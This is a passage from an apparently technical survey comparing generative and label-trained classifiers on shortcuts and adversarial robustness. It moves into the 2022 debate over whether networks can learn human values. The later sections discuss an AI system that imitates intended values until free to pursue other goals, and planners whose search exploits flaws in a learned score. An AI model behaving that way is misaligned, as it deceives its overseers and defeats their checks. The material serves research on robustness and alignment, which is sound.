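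Li and colleagues' matched test included both GPT-style arrangements. With the label last, worst-group accuracy was 35.4% in their test, compared with 54.0% for the large GPT-2 here. With the label first, it was 61.4% in their test, compared with 36.7% for the large GPT-2.

One reason for the difference may be that one classifier labels comments as toxic more readily than the other. Few comments in the dataset are toxic, and a classifier that labels more of them as toxic becomes more accurate on toxic comments and less accurate on the rest. Li and colleagues selected models by an accuracy that counts both classes equally, and their generative classifier scored 79.8% on average. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues selected models by a score that weights each class by its size, and their large generative classifier scored 90.0%. If the worst group consists of toxic comments, Li and colleagues' selection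 method raises worst-group accuracy even if both models have learned the same features. Comparing the classifiers at the same false-alarm rate would show how much of the difference remains.

The zeros in the table also seem to come from class imbalance. Both small models that scored 0.0% had an average accuracy of 88.6%, and their other reported score matches that of a classifier that calls every comment non-toxic. Such a classifier fails on every group of toxic comments without using any shortcut. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

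The wider set of studies differs in several other ways:

- Li and colleagues used large diffusion models for pictures, while Yang and colleagues used variational autoencoders, which model natural pictures less well.
- Jaini and colleagues' generators had learned from large collections of captioned pictures, so their training data may have included much of what the tests treat as a shift.
- In Yang and colleagues' patch experiment, no training picture showed a patch on someone who was not blond, whereas the other datasets contain at least some exceptions to their shortcuts.
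- Yang and colleagues reversed the shortcut at test time, Li and colleagues mostly measured the worst group, and *CNS-Bench* changed the weather and the style.

### When each approach does better

Li and colleagues studied the Gaussian example more fully by varying the strength of the spurious feature and of the noise, with 32 training examples and about a thousand features. Where the noise was strong, LDA did better on both ordinary and minority examples, because logistic regression used the noise to fit its few training examples. Where the noise was weak, logistic regression did better on both. Between these two regions, logistic regression did better on ordinary examples and LDA did better on minority examples. They place CelebA and CivilComments in this middle region, and Waterbirds and FMoW in the region with strong noise.

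A strong shortcut signal should also affect the two methods differently. If the spurious feature takes the values $+3$ and $-3$ instead of $+1$ and $-1$, its mean triples and its variance grows ninefold. LDA's weight on it then falls to a third, so its contribution to the score is unchanged. A label-trained network learns a strong signal faster, and with limited data or training it may never shift enough weight back to the core feature. LDA therefore has its clearest advantage when the core feature is reliable, the shortcut signal is strong and there are few examples.

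The amount of data mattered on real text too, but only for large enough models. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues compared text classifiers trained from scratch. With twelve layers, the generative models beat the label-trained encoder on small training sets. With one layer, every method performed close to chance on small training sets, and only the encoder kept improving as the data grew. This fits their view that predicting the text and predicting the label compete for capacity in a small network.

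## Resistance to small adversarial changes

An attacker with access to a classifier can compute which slight change to each pixel in a picture of a cow lowers the score for "cow", then apply all the changes at once. Researchers usually limit the total change in one of three ways. The $L_\infty$ limit caps the change to any single pixel value, the $L_2$ limit caps the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the $L_0$ limit caps the number of pixels changed. *Robust accuracy* is the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. The measured value is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack may exist.

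### Why an altered picture should look improbable

A label-trained network assigns a label to every possible input, even one that resembles no photograph. If a faint pattern pushes a picture of a cow across the boundary between classes, the network may label it "camel" with high confidence. A generative classifier also computes how probable the picture is under each label. The altered picture still looks nothing like a camel, so $p(x\mid\text{camel})$ should stay low. If the pattern is unlike anything in real photographs, $p(x\mid\text{cow})$ should fall too, and the system can reject the picture as improbable under every class. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) relates this to the conjecture that adversarial examples lie far from the region that real data occupy.

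The choice of label, however, depends only on a ratio:

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{cow})}{p(x\mid\text{camel})}.$$

A conditional generative model classifies a picture by comparing its likelihood under each class, so an attacker succeeds by changing the sign of the log-likelihood ratio between two classes. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) shows that this ratio is small compared with the two log-likelihoods. With ten classes, a lead of about 14 nats over every other class is enough for 99.999% confidence, while the log-likelihood of a whole picture is thousands of nats. Spread over the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph, the lead is less than 0.005 nats per value. The model therefore gives a picture almost the same likelihood with the wrong label as with the right one, and a likelihood threshold can't separate them.

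The same imbalance affects training. Knowing which of ten classes a picture belongs to raises its log-likelihood by at most 2.3 nats, so maximum likelihood training does little to make a model learn the classes well. Fetaya and colleagues trained a flow model, which turns a picture into simple random variables by reversible steps and so gives an exact likelihood. On CIFAR-10 it classified 56.8% of pictures correctly. Adding a label loss raised this to 83.2% and made the likelihood slightly worse.

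### A nearly perfect model that fails

Fetaya and colleagues also prove that fitting the data well does not guarantee robustness to attacks. In their construction, almost all examples of class 0 lie in a thin shell just outside a ball, and a small share $\lambda_1$ lie inside the ball. Class 1 lies mostly in a distant shell, with an even smaller share $\lambda_2$ inside the ball. A point inside the ball therefore almost certainly belongs to class 0. The model fits class 1 perfectly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and its thin shell.

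Take 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 and a shell 0.01 thick. In so many dimensions nearly all the volume is near the surface, and the ball holds only

$$1.01^{-3072}\approx5\times10^{-14}$$

of the combined volume. With $\lambda_1=0.001$ and $\lambda_2=0.000001$, the true odds inside the ball are 1,000 to 1 for class 0, but the model gives odds of about 20 million to 1 for class 1. Yet its average log-likelihood is only about 0.01 nats below that of the true distribution, because so few examples fall inside the ball. An attacker can move almost any example of class 0 inwards by at most 0.01 and change its label. The model's likelihood rises when this happens, so a check for improbable inputs finds nothing.

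### Digits, aeroplanes and frogs

The construction shows that failure is possible, but early experiments on handwritten digits suggested that generative classifiers might avoid it in practice. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained one variational autoencoder per digit. Their model, ABS, classifies a picture by searching each autoencoder's codes for the one that best reproduces the picture, then comparing the fits. A second version, Binary ABS, first turns every pixel black or white.

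They compared both models with an ordinary network and with an adversarially trained one from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Each step of *adversarial training* alters the pictures to mislead the current network, then teaches it the correct labels for the altered pictures. The table gives accuracy under the most effective of many attacks on each picture.

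| Limit on the change | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| $L_2$ up to 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| $L_\infty$ up to 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| $L_0$ up to 12 pixels | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

Adversarial training helped most against the kind of change used in training, but the network did worse than an ordinary one when only a few pixels changed. ABS was weak against the kind of change that adversarial training handled best. Binary ABS did well under the $L_\infty$ limit, but much of that came from converting the images to black and white, since an ordinary network with the same step scored 64%. The changes that fooled ABS often made a digit look halfway to another digit, whereas those that fooled the ordinary network were almost invisible.

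Schott and colleagues warn that their model may have had an unfair advantage because its search over codes prevents attackers from computing its gradients. The model also did not scale easily, and a preliminary version classified only 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma tested whether hidden gradients explained the robustness of their generative classifiers. If a defence only hides its gradients, attacks that don't need them should work better than attacks that do. Instead, attacks with exact gradients worked better, leaving 2% to 30% accuracy on digits, depending on the design, while attacks with estimated gradients left 56% to 79%. Hidden gradients are therefore an unlikely explanation for their results. The generative classifiers were generally more robust than the label-trained ones, but a strong attack still broke most of them.

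The experiments on photographs only tested telling aeroplanes from frogs, because the fully generative models scored below 50% on the full ten-class CIFAR-10 task. The generative models were still more robust. Another model, which learned to generate pictures but predicted the label through a separate, direct path, was less robust. This matches the shortcut experiments, where learning $p(x)$ alongside the label also gave no protection. Network design mattered too, since forcing all information through a narrow code helped against $L_\infty$ attacks, even in a label-trained model.

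Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the classifier and the likelihood check together. One attack, which used only the model's decisions and started from a real picture of another class, always succeeded on CIFAR-10 but never on digits. A gradient-based attack on the same CIFAR-10 models got past both the classifier and the check only 3% to 6% of the time, so testing with that attack alone would have made the defence look excellent.

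Blends of two pictures help explain the difference. The model assigned a much lower probability to a halfway blend of two digits than to either digit, but a higher probability to a halfway blend of two photographs than to either photograph, so no improbable region separated the classes of photographs. Attacks can also target the likelihoods themselves. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) tested such attacks on two flow models and found that adversarial training made the models more robust but lowered the likelihood of unaltered data. A mixed form of training kept most of that likelihood.

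### Diffusion classifiers and certificates

Diffusion models made generative classifiers much more accurate on natural photographs. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compares the denoising error under each label, as in the shortcut experiments, but first adjusts the input to make it more probable under the model, which should undo part of an attack. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reports that such classifiers reach state-of-the-art robustness in tests against several types of attack. They don't need adversarial examples in training, so they are not fitted to one type of change.

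The 2024 work also seeks a *certificate*, a proof that no change below a given size can alter the label of a particular picture. Tests can miss a strong attack, but a certificate covers every attack within its limit. Schott and colleagues had derived one for ABS. Its score depends on the squared distance between the picture and the best reconstruction, so a change of length $\epsilon$ can lower the score for the correct digit by at most

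$$\frac{\epsilon\,\lVert G(z)-x\rVert}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $G(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\sigma$ the assumed pixel noise. A similar bound limits how far the other digits' scores can rise. Together they guaranteed an average $L_2$ distance of 0.69, provided the search found the best codes. The smallest successful changes that attacks found had a median of 2.3, so much of the apparent robustness had no proof behind it.

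Diffusion classifiers can be combined with *randomised smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has probability $q$ on a noisy copy, no change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $q=0.99$, the radius is 0.58. In practice $q$ comes from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence and applies to the vote, not to a single run.

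A certified label can still be wrong. A classifier could label a cow on sand a camel, with proof that no small change to the image would alter that label. A certificate also covers only changes up to a certain size. A common test on CIFAR-10 allows every value in the image to change by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Such a change can have an $L_2$ length of 1.74, three times the radius in the example.

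### When randomness looks like robustness

Diffusion defences are hard to test because they draw fresh noise for every image and their gradients run through many passes of a large network. A change that an attacker optimises for one draw of noise may fail on the next. Researchers usually address this by averaging the gradient over many draws, which multiplies the already heavy computation. If they use too few draws or approximate the gradients to save computation, their attack may be too weak and make the defence look more robust than it is.

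*Diffusion purification* shows how large the error can be. It adds noise to a picture, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary label-trained classifier. It is not a generative classifier, but it has the same sources of difficulty. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, trace the published robust accuracy figures for CIFAR-10. The original study reported 70.64%. Two reassessments with better gradients found 46.84% and 45.83%, and a third, which removed the randomness, found 16.8%.

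In their own experiments, Liu and Wei gave the attacker the same noise that the defence would use at test time.

| Dataset | Different noise | Gradient averaged over draws | Same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Attacks computed for two draws of the noise pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a correlation of 0.08. Averaging over draws raised the correlation with the best attack only to 0.17, so it was a poor substitute for knowing the noise.

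The last column measures the network's robustness when the noise is held fixed. This test gives the attacker more knowledge than they would usually have against a deployed system, so it may understate the protection in practice. But the gain in the first column depends on the attack being weak, and in the middle column a better attack already removes part of that gain.

Liu and Wei found that purification still gave some protection with the noise fixed because it brought neighbouring pictures closer together, shrinking a neighbourhood's radius from 1.00 to 0.24 and an attacker's change along with it. Stronger purification shrank the neighbourhood more, and robust accuracy rose accordingly. Purification also moved an altered picture farther from the original, from an $L_2$ distance of about 1.1 to 3.6, although its designers had thought it moved the picture closer.

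These results don't transfer directly to diffusion classifiers, whose final decision involves no network trained on labels, but they are a reason for caution about robustness claims based on tests alone. RobustBench, a standard ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop when they classify, because adaptive attacks often break them.

### Classifiers on frozen diffusion features

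A less compute-intensive approach uses a diffusion model only for its features. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, added noise to each picture, passed it through a frozen diffusion model that had trained without labels, and trained a small classifier on the activations. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Their best classifier, which used an attention layer, scored 73% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 56% under attack, while an ordinary fine-tuned transformer fell from 98% to zero. They conclude that the method gives useful robustness with little compute, though less than the best adversarially trained networks achieve.

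The figures for the best classifier seem inconsistent. AutoAttack includes a version of the APGD attack, so it should never leave more pictures correctly classified than APGD alone, but APGD left 44% and AutoAttack left 56%. The accuracy of classifiers with a single linear layer fell to 4% or 5% under AutoAttack.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, repeated the test on one of the attention classifiers and averaged over the noise, and the classifier's robust accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. They also fixed the noise and fitted a linear probe to another diffusion model. The probe withstood very small changes better than an ordinary network did but was not competitive at the usual size limits. Denoising therefore seems to produce somewhat robust features, and most of the larger advantage reported in 2025 came from randomness.

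### Diffusion models as teachers

Adversarial training changes the label loss without adding any prediction of the input:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ -\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i).$$

The inner step searches for the worst allowed change $\delta_i$ to each picture, and the outer step trains the network on the changed pictures. Madry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way in 2017. Much of the progress since then has come from training on additional pictures generated by diffusion models.

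Huang and colleagues used a diffusion model in a second way. During training, an extra loss moves the classifier's representation of an altered picture closer to a frozen diffusion model's representation of a noisy copy of the original. They discard the diffusion model after training, so classification is no slower and needs no random noise. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and generated pictures | Adversarial training | With diffusion features |
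|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 million | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 million | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 million | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet, 4 million | 54.3% | 56.4% |

The rows also differ in network and length of training, but generated pictures clearly contributed more to the progress than the extra loss did. The extra loss helped in every row and also raised accuracy on unaltered pictures. It made the classifier spread its information across more directions. Without generated pictures, the number of directions needed to keep 99% of its ordinary accuracy rose from 14 to 42.

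In one control, Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder on equally noisy pictures, but with labels, and used its features as the target. Robust accuracy with a million generated pictures fell to 62.6%, below the 63.4% of adversarial training alone, so training on noisy pictures was not enough to improve robustness. Predicting the input was not enough either. When they used features from a masked autoencoder as the target on ImageNet, training collapsed, as it did with CLIP and DINOv3. These results suggest that learning to remove noise in particular helps, although the gain over plain adversarial training in this comparison was less than one point.

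### Features that predict but break easily

All these defences treat adversarial examples as a fault in how a model represents the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose instead that classifiers use real regularities that people don't notice and that small changes can reverse. They altered each training picture slightly until a network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the picture with that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered pictures far better than chance, so the small changes must have contained patterns that go with those labels in real data.

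A simple calculation shows why this matters for generative classifiers. Suppose a picture has 3,000 independent values, each slightly higher on average for cows (by 0.05 standard deviations) and slightly lower for camels (by the same amount). One value is almost worthless as evidence, but their sum classifies 99.7% of pictures correctly, since

$$\Phi\!\left(0.05\sqrt{3000}\right)=\Phi(2.74)\approx0.997.$$

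An attacker who lowers every value by 0.1 gives a cow exactly the distribution of values that camels have. Even under an exact model of the data, the picture is then entirely plausible as a camel. For a typical cow, the change shifts the evidence from the values from 15 nats in favour of "cow" to 15 nats in favour of "camel". An outline that is right 95% of the time adds only 2.9 nats, too little to restore the correct label. Better modelling of the inputs would therefore help against attacks that exploit errors in the model, as in Fetaya and colleagues' construction, but not against attacks that exploit patterns that do predict the label.

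Adversarial training handles this case by making the faint values useless during training. The network then does better to rely on the outline, though it loses some accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training also changes what a network encodes. They started from noise and adjusted it until its representation matched that of a chosen photograph. The result looked like the photograph when the classifier was adversarially trained, but not when it was an ordinary one. A network can therefore learn features from which a picture can be roughly recovered, even if the network was never trained to predict pictures.

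### From small changes to new places

Changing each pixel by 3% can't turn a meadow into sand, so if grass predicts the label throughout the training set, adversarial training doesn't discourage the model from using it. Adversarial training may even increase the model's reliance on grass by making fainter evidence about the animal unreliable.

The experimental results are consistent with this. On digit images, adversarial training against changes within one limit did not even protect against changes within another. In *CNS-Bench*, a diffusion classifier lost more accuracy than a label-trained transformer. When Taori and others compared ImageNet models on newly collected photographs in 2020, adversarially trained networks mostly showed little or no effective robustness.

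## Recognising a concept, sampling it and maximising it

An attacker who starts from a real photograph and can change each pixel by only 3% ends up with an image close to that photograph. A search without that limit can start from random pixels and keep any change that raises the score for "cow". Its result depends on what the score measures, and a score that works well for identifying animals can work poorly for generating images of them.

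### Two bell curves

Suppose cows and camels differ in a single measurement, $x$. Among cows it follows a bell curve with mean $+1$ and standard deviation 1, and among camels one with mean $-1$ and the same spread. If both animals are equally common, the log-odds of "cow" are

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{cow})}{p(x\mid\text{camel})}=\frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2}=2x.$$

A classifier that uses this formula labels 84% of animals correctly, which is the highest accuracy possible with this measurement. At $x=1$ it gives "cow" a probability of 88%. At $x=10$ the probability is two parts in a billion short of 100%, and the log-odds rise without limit as $x$ grows.

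The density of cows, by contrast, peaks at $x=1$. At $x=10$ it has fallen to $e^{-40.5}$ of its peak, or about $3\times10^{-18}$, and only roughly one cow in $10^{19}$ would have a value that high.

Recognising a cow means choosing the better label for a given $x$. Sampling one means drawing $x$ from the cow distribution, which gives a value between $-1$ and 3 about 95% of the time. Maximising means searching for the $x$ with the highest score. The search stops at $x = 1$ if the score is the density, but it never stops if the score is the classifier's confidence.

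In many dimensions, the point of highest density doesn't show what typical samples look like. If a picture had 3,072 independent, normally distributed values, each with a standard deviation of 1, nearly every sample would lie about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ units from the mean. The mean has the highest density, but it lacks the individual variation found in every real example.

### What Bayes' rule cancels

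A generative classifier confidently labels $x=10$ "cow", even though its own model of cows makes that input extremely unlikely. The likelihood of $x=10$ is about $10^{-18}$ for "cow" and $2\times10^{-27}$ for "camel". Bayes' rule compares the two likelihoods only with each other, so the classifier favours "cow" by 490 million to one, the same odds as a classifier that never modelled $x$.

We can check whether an input is typical only if we keep $p(x)$ as a separate number. Even then, the check can miss altered photographs, since Fetaya and colleagues found some with ordinary likelihoods.

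Whether the confidence keeps rising also depends on the alternative to "cow". If the camels have a standard deviation of 2 and everything else stays the same, the confidence peaks at 80%, at $x=1.67$. At $x=10$ the classifier is almost certain that the animal is a camel, because the wider camel curve has a higher density there. A classifier trained against a broad enough class of "everything else" could therefore be most confident near real cows. For images, that class would have to cover every array of pixels that the search might reach, which no training set comes close to doing.

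### Classifier guidance

A generator and a classifier can also work together. Bayes' rule in logarithms is

$$\log p(x\mid y)=\log p(x)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y).$$

The last term does not depend on $x$, so it disappears from the gradient:

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x).$$

*Classifier guidance* uses this identity to steer a diffusion model that has learned pictures in general. At each denoising step, the model's noise prediction supplies the first gradient, since

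$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)\approx-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The second gradient comes from a classifier trained on equally noisy pictures. The first gradient moves the picture towards things that occur, and the second towards things that look like cows.

Developers often multiply the classifier's gradient by a weight $w$, which corresponds to a density proportional to $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^w$. In the original example, with equal spreads, $w=1$ gives exactly the cow distribution. The peak moves from 1 to 1.65 with $w=10$ and to 2.45 with $w=100$. The peak moves slowly because the classifier's gradient shrinks as its confidence nears 100%, and there would be no peak without the $p(x)$ term.

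### The argument from faces

These distinctions were central to a 2022 dispute over whether a network could learn human values well enough to act on them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looked for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably destroy what people care about. One step in that argument is that value is "fragile". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that omitting one component from a description of human values could ruin the result. If the description left out boredom, for example, the best future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

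Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense. A face without a nose no longer looks human, yet a network that learns from photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose. She showed eight unselected computer-generated faces, and all looked normal. A child drawing from memory may leave out a component, and so may a person writing down human values from memory. A network trained on many examples makes smaller errors, spread over the whole, and Yudkowsky's examples provide little evidence about errors of that kind.

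Grace adds that human values are a region, not a point, because people would differ even after long reflection. If $d$ is the distance between the values a system learned and the values its trainers intended, $d$ need only be small enough to keep the learned values near that region. More data should reduce $d$. The one exception Grace names is a system that understands its situation and imitates the intended values until it is free to act on others. For such a system, $d$ could be arbitrarily large.

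The distance $d$, averaged over ordinary cases, can be small even when the best cases under each score are far apart. In the bell-curve example, a score of $2x$ and the log density $-(x-1)^2/2$ both rise steadily from $x=-1$ to $x=1$, so they rank any two animals in that range the same way. Beyond $x=1$, the log density falls while $2x$ keeps rising without limit.

### The most face-like image

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted that AI systems can learn what a face is. But he objected that, of all possible images, the one such a system would rate most face-like would not look very human. His objection was about maximisation, whereas Grace's pictures were samples.

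Yudkowsky had made a similar objection years earlier to a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then act to increase it. Yudkowsky predicted that such a machine would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine that recognised happiness better than humans do would not mistake those for happy people. However, high accuracy on human faces does not determine how the recogniser scores objects it has never been shown.

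One commenter on Grace's essay thought Soares had chosen the wrong test. A face generator turns a list of random numbers, its *latents*, into a picture, and setting every latent to zero selects the most probable list. The commenter tried this and got a normal face. This is reasonable evidence that the generator works at the centre of its range, but the most probable latents need not give the most probable picture, because the generator stretches some regions and compresses others. For example, if $z$ follows a standard bell curve and the output is $e^z$, the most probable $z$ is 0, which gives an output of 1, but the density of the output peaks at 0.37.

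Another commenter replied that neither kind of "most probable" matters to someone who wants an excellent result. The most probable essay under a language model is perhaps a single word, or one word repeated if the score corrects for length. A writer who wants a very good essay needs a reliable way to judge quality. The critics of the analogy are right about this, because Grace's faces show that a network can produce typical examples of a complex concept, but not how well any network would rank exceptional ones.

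The generator behind her faces nevertheless learned under a kind of maximisation. It was a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network produces pictures while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from photographs. The generator's training pushes it towards whatever the discriminator accepts as real. Odd pictures that fool the discriminator don't last, because its own training continues and it learns to reject them. With perfect training, its output would be

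$$D(x)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{generated}}(x)}.$$

Once the generator matches the photographs exactly, the discriminator's output $D$ is one half for every picture that either source produces, and training does not determine its value for other pictures. The final discriminator therefore does not measure how face-like a picture is. The generated faces stayed human because new comparisons with real photographs kept correcting the discriminator. This supports Grace's case only if a judge of plans can get equally good corrections.

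### Must a score for plans withstand a search?

The critics' next premise is that an AI system would use its learned values as a score to maximise. In one common design, a world model predicts the outcomes of actions, a value network scores those outcomes, and a search program compares thousands of action sequences and carries out the one with the best score. Suppose the system is meant to make diamonds, but its value network also gives a high score to an easily made imitation that never came up in training. Once the system can make imitations, the search selects them, without any intent to cheat, because they score highly and take less effort to make than diamonds.

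Others in the debate deny that a capable agent would plan this way. People build on methods that worked before, rather than listing all possible plans and accepting whichever one feels best. They also avoid procedures likely to fool them, such as paying someone to devise the most convincing proposal. An agent rewarded in training for real diamonds would be in the habit of thinking about geology and furnaces, but not of looking for gaps in its own idea of a diamond. On this view, the concept only has to hold up in ordinary new situations, which is easier than withstanding a deliberate search for errors.

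The reply is strongest against an exhaustive search over all plans. It is weaker when the agent works in a new environment, where it may come across an imitation on the same path as the genuine object. Retraining the value network after each mistake would help, as retraining helps the discriminator, but only if someone notices the mistake.

Grace gives a separate reason to doubt the premise elsewhere in the essay, where she argues that a system can reliably push towards a goal without maximising anything. A house-tidying robot could be a huge set of reflexes, such as moving north when in the hallway, with no tendency to find strange new ways to tidy. If maximisers are hard to use without causing damage, she expects buyers to prefer systems that maximise less. A society of such systems would seldom meet Soares's test, although competition might still reward the ones that search harder.

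Plans are also harder for people to check than faces. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture looks like a face, and that is the only requirement. But a plan can look successful when it isn't. For example, a plan to protect a diamond can seem to have worked because a thief has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the vault's camera. In such cases, training on human judgments rewards plans that only look successful.

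The harm an error does also depends on how the model is used. If a generator produces one badly deformed face in a million, the user can reload the page. A system that makes 10,000 consequential decisions a day with the same error rate will make a serious mistake about every 100 days, and a low average error doesn't limit how bad that mistake can be.

### Typicality as a constraint

Classifier guidance suggests a compromise, which is to raise the score while staying close to what normally happens. Let $p$ be the distribution of typical outputs, $s$ the score and $\pi$ the distribution the system should produce. One can maximise

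$$\mathbb E_\pi[s(x)]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,p),$$

where the second term penalises departures from $p$ and a larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty. The solution is

$$\pi(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

If $p$ is the cow distribution and $s(x)=x$, the whole bell curve moves to a mean of $1+\beta$. At $\beta=1$ the typical output is 2, an ordinary cow on the high side. At $\beta=9$ it is 10, and the constraint no longer keeps the output near the cow distribution. Unlike the classifier's probability, this score never levels off, so how close the output stays to ordinary cows depends entirely on $\beta$.

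A defender of Grace's analogy proposed that AI systems could plan this way, using a learned score to guide a diffusion model that generates realistic futures. The commenter also reported that stronger guidance in existing planners of this type produces plans that score higher but are less realistic, as the formula implies.

Critics answered that the method works for faces because faces are common in the training pictures. One predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces could hardly be guided to produce a good face. The futures people most want may be just as rare in the data, and a cure for a disease that has never been curable is untypical by definition. In the bell-curve example, if only values above 6 were useful, an unguided generator would need about 3.5 million samples to produce a useful one. Guidance would need fewer samples, but it would rely on the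 score in a range where nobody has tested it.

Defenders of this approach expect developers to update the model of what is typical by retraining the planner on its own results. New methods would then gradually become typical, much as people expand their skills. This allows progress in small steps, and someone can check each step before the next. Retraining helps less when a goal requires one large step, and each round also trains the planner on any errors that the checks missed.

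A typical plan can also be a bad one. A generator trained on records of human decisions will reproduce the mistakes that are common in those records, because a penalty on unusual plans doesn't filter them out.

### Alignment by default

A system would need a smaller correction if prediction had already taught it the right concept. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a reason to expect this. Most details of a physical object have no effect far away, because noise drowns them out. To predict a planet's orbit, an astronomer can replace the star with a point of the same mass. Formally, a summary $f(X)$ is enough for predicting distant things $Y$ if

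$$p(Y\mid X)=p(Y\mid f(X)).$$

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most systems have summaries far smaller than the systems themselves, that many kinds of learner converge on roughly the same summaries, and that these summaries are the concepts people use every day. For example, people who have never seen snow have no word for it, but they quickly recognise it as a kind of thing when it first falls.

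*Alignment by default* is the hope that a network trained to predict the world might form a simple representation of human values, so that a second stage of training with labels would only have to identify it. This resembles the pretrained networks whose bird features needed only a new final layer. Wentworth first gave a probability of about 70% that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and later 85% or more. He was less certain that values themselves are natural abstractions, and differences between cultures are a reason for that doubt.

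A few labels can be enough to point to a concept the predictor already represents. Picking one concept out of a million takes 20 bits, which could in principle come from as few as 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers. But the predictor probably also represents "what the labellers approve of", and wherever the labellers are mistaken, that concept fits their labels better than "what is good" does.

Wentworth suggested that noisy labels might help. Suppose the raters are systematically wrong on 1% of 10,000 examples, and 5% of all labels are also flipped at random. The data then favour the raters' approval over real goodness by about 260 nats. If 40% of the labels are flipped instead, the advantage falls to about 8 nats, while the labels still carry some 290 bits, more than enough to choose among a million concepts. A learner that prefers simple explanations and needs 50 extra nats to represent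 the raters' mistakes would choose approval at 5% noise and goodness at 40%. But noise only weakens the evidence for approval and never reverses it, so with 100,000 labels the 8 nats become 80 and the learner chooses approval again.

### Knowing a concept and pursuing it

A system could represent human values perfectly and still do nothing to promote them. Even a system with some other goal would benefit from an accurate model of human morality, because the model would help it predict what people will resist and what will persuade them. Soares's second question, whether anyone can aim a system at a human concept, is about the gap between representing values and pursuing them.

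Participants in the 2022 dispute disagreed about whether the gap had always been the main worry. Several remembered spending years explaining that an AI would understand human values but not care about them. Another pointed to a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky said the real problem was communicating the boundaries of a category like "good", which no training data can fully specify. If that was the problem, networks that learn subtle concepts from examples are real progress.

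Timing connects the two positions. Trainers can use a learned concept as a goal only if the network acquires it while they can still change what the network does. Grace's example of faces is evidence that networks learn complex concepts early, but not evidence about which of its concepts a system will end up acting on. She allows an exception for a system that only imitates the intended values. Such a system has learned the concept but pursues something else.

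### Premises that experiments can test

Soares's claim about faces can be tested experimentally. Researchers can search for the image that a face classifier scores highest, ask people whether it looks human, and repeat the search with broader negative examples or a penalty on untypical images. The result probably depends on how the classifier was trained, since Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues recovered recognisable pictures only from adversarially trained networks. If the highest-scoring image looked human, that would refute Soares's claim about faces. An inhuman image would not prove that the network lacks the concept of a face, because an image that maximally excited a person's face recognition might look strange too.

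Two of the commenters' predictions are equally easy to check. One is that a generator will drift into producing inhuman faces if it keeps training after its discriminator stops learning. The other is about the diffusion model that was never trained on faces. Researchers have measured how far a search can raise a score for text, rather than pictures, before quality falls.

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that simple probes will find the same concepts in networks with different designs and training data. Results so far are mixed. Probes found the board state in the Othello models, but the orbit model showed no sign of Newton's law. Experimenters can also test whether labels select the intended concept, using tasks where they know the truth and give the raters a known blind spot.

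Other premises cannot be tested yet. No one has a reference score for human values against which to measure $d$. Experiments on present systems cannot show whether the best futures lie far from anything in the training data, or how hard later systems will search, which depends partly on what their developers choose to build.

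## Reward models under optimisation pressure

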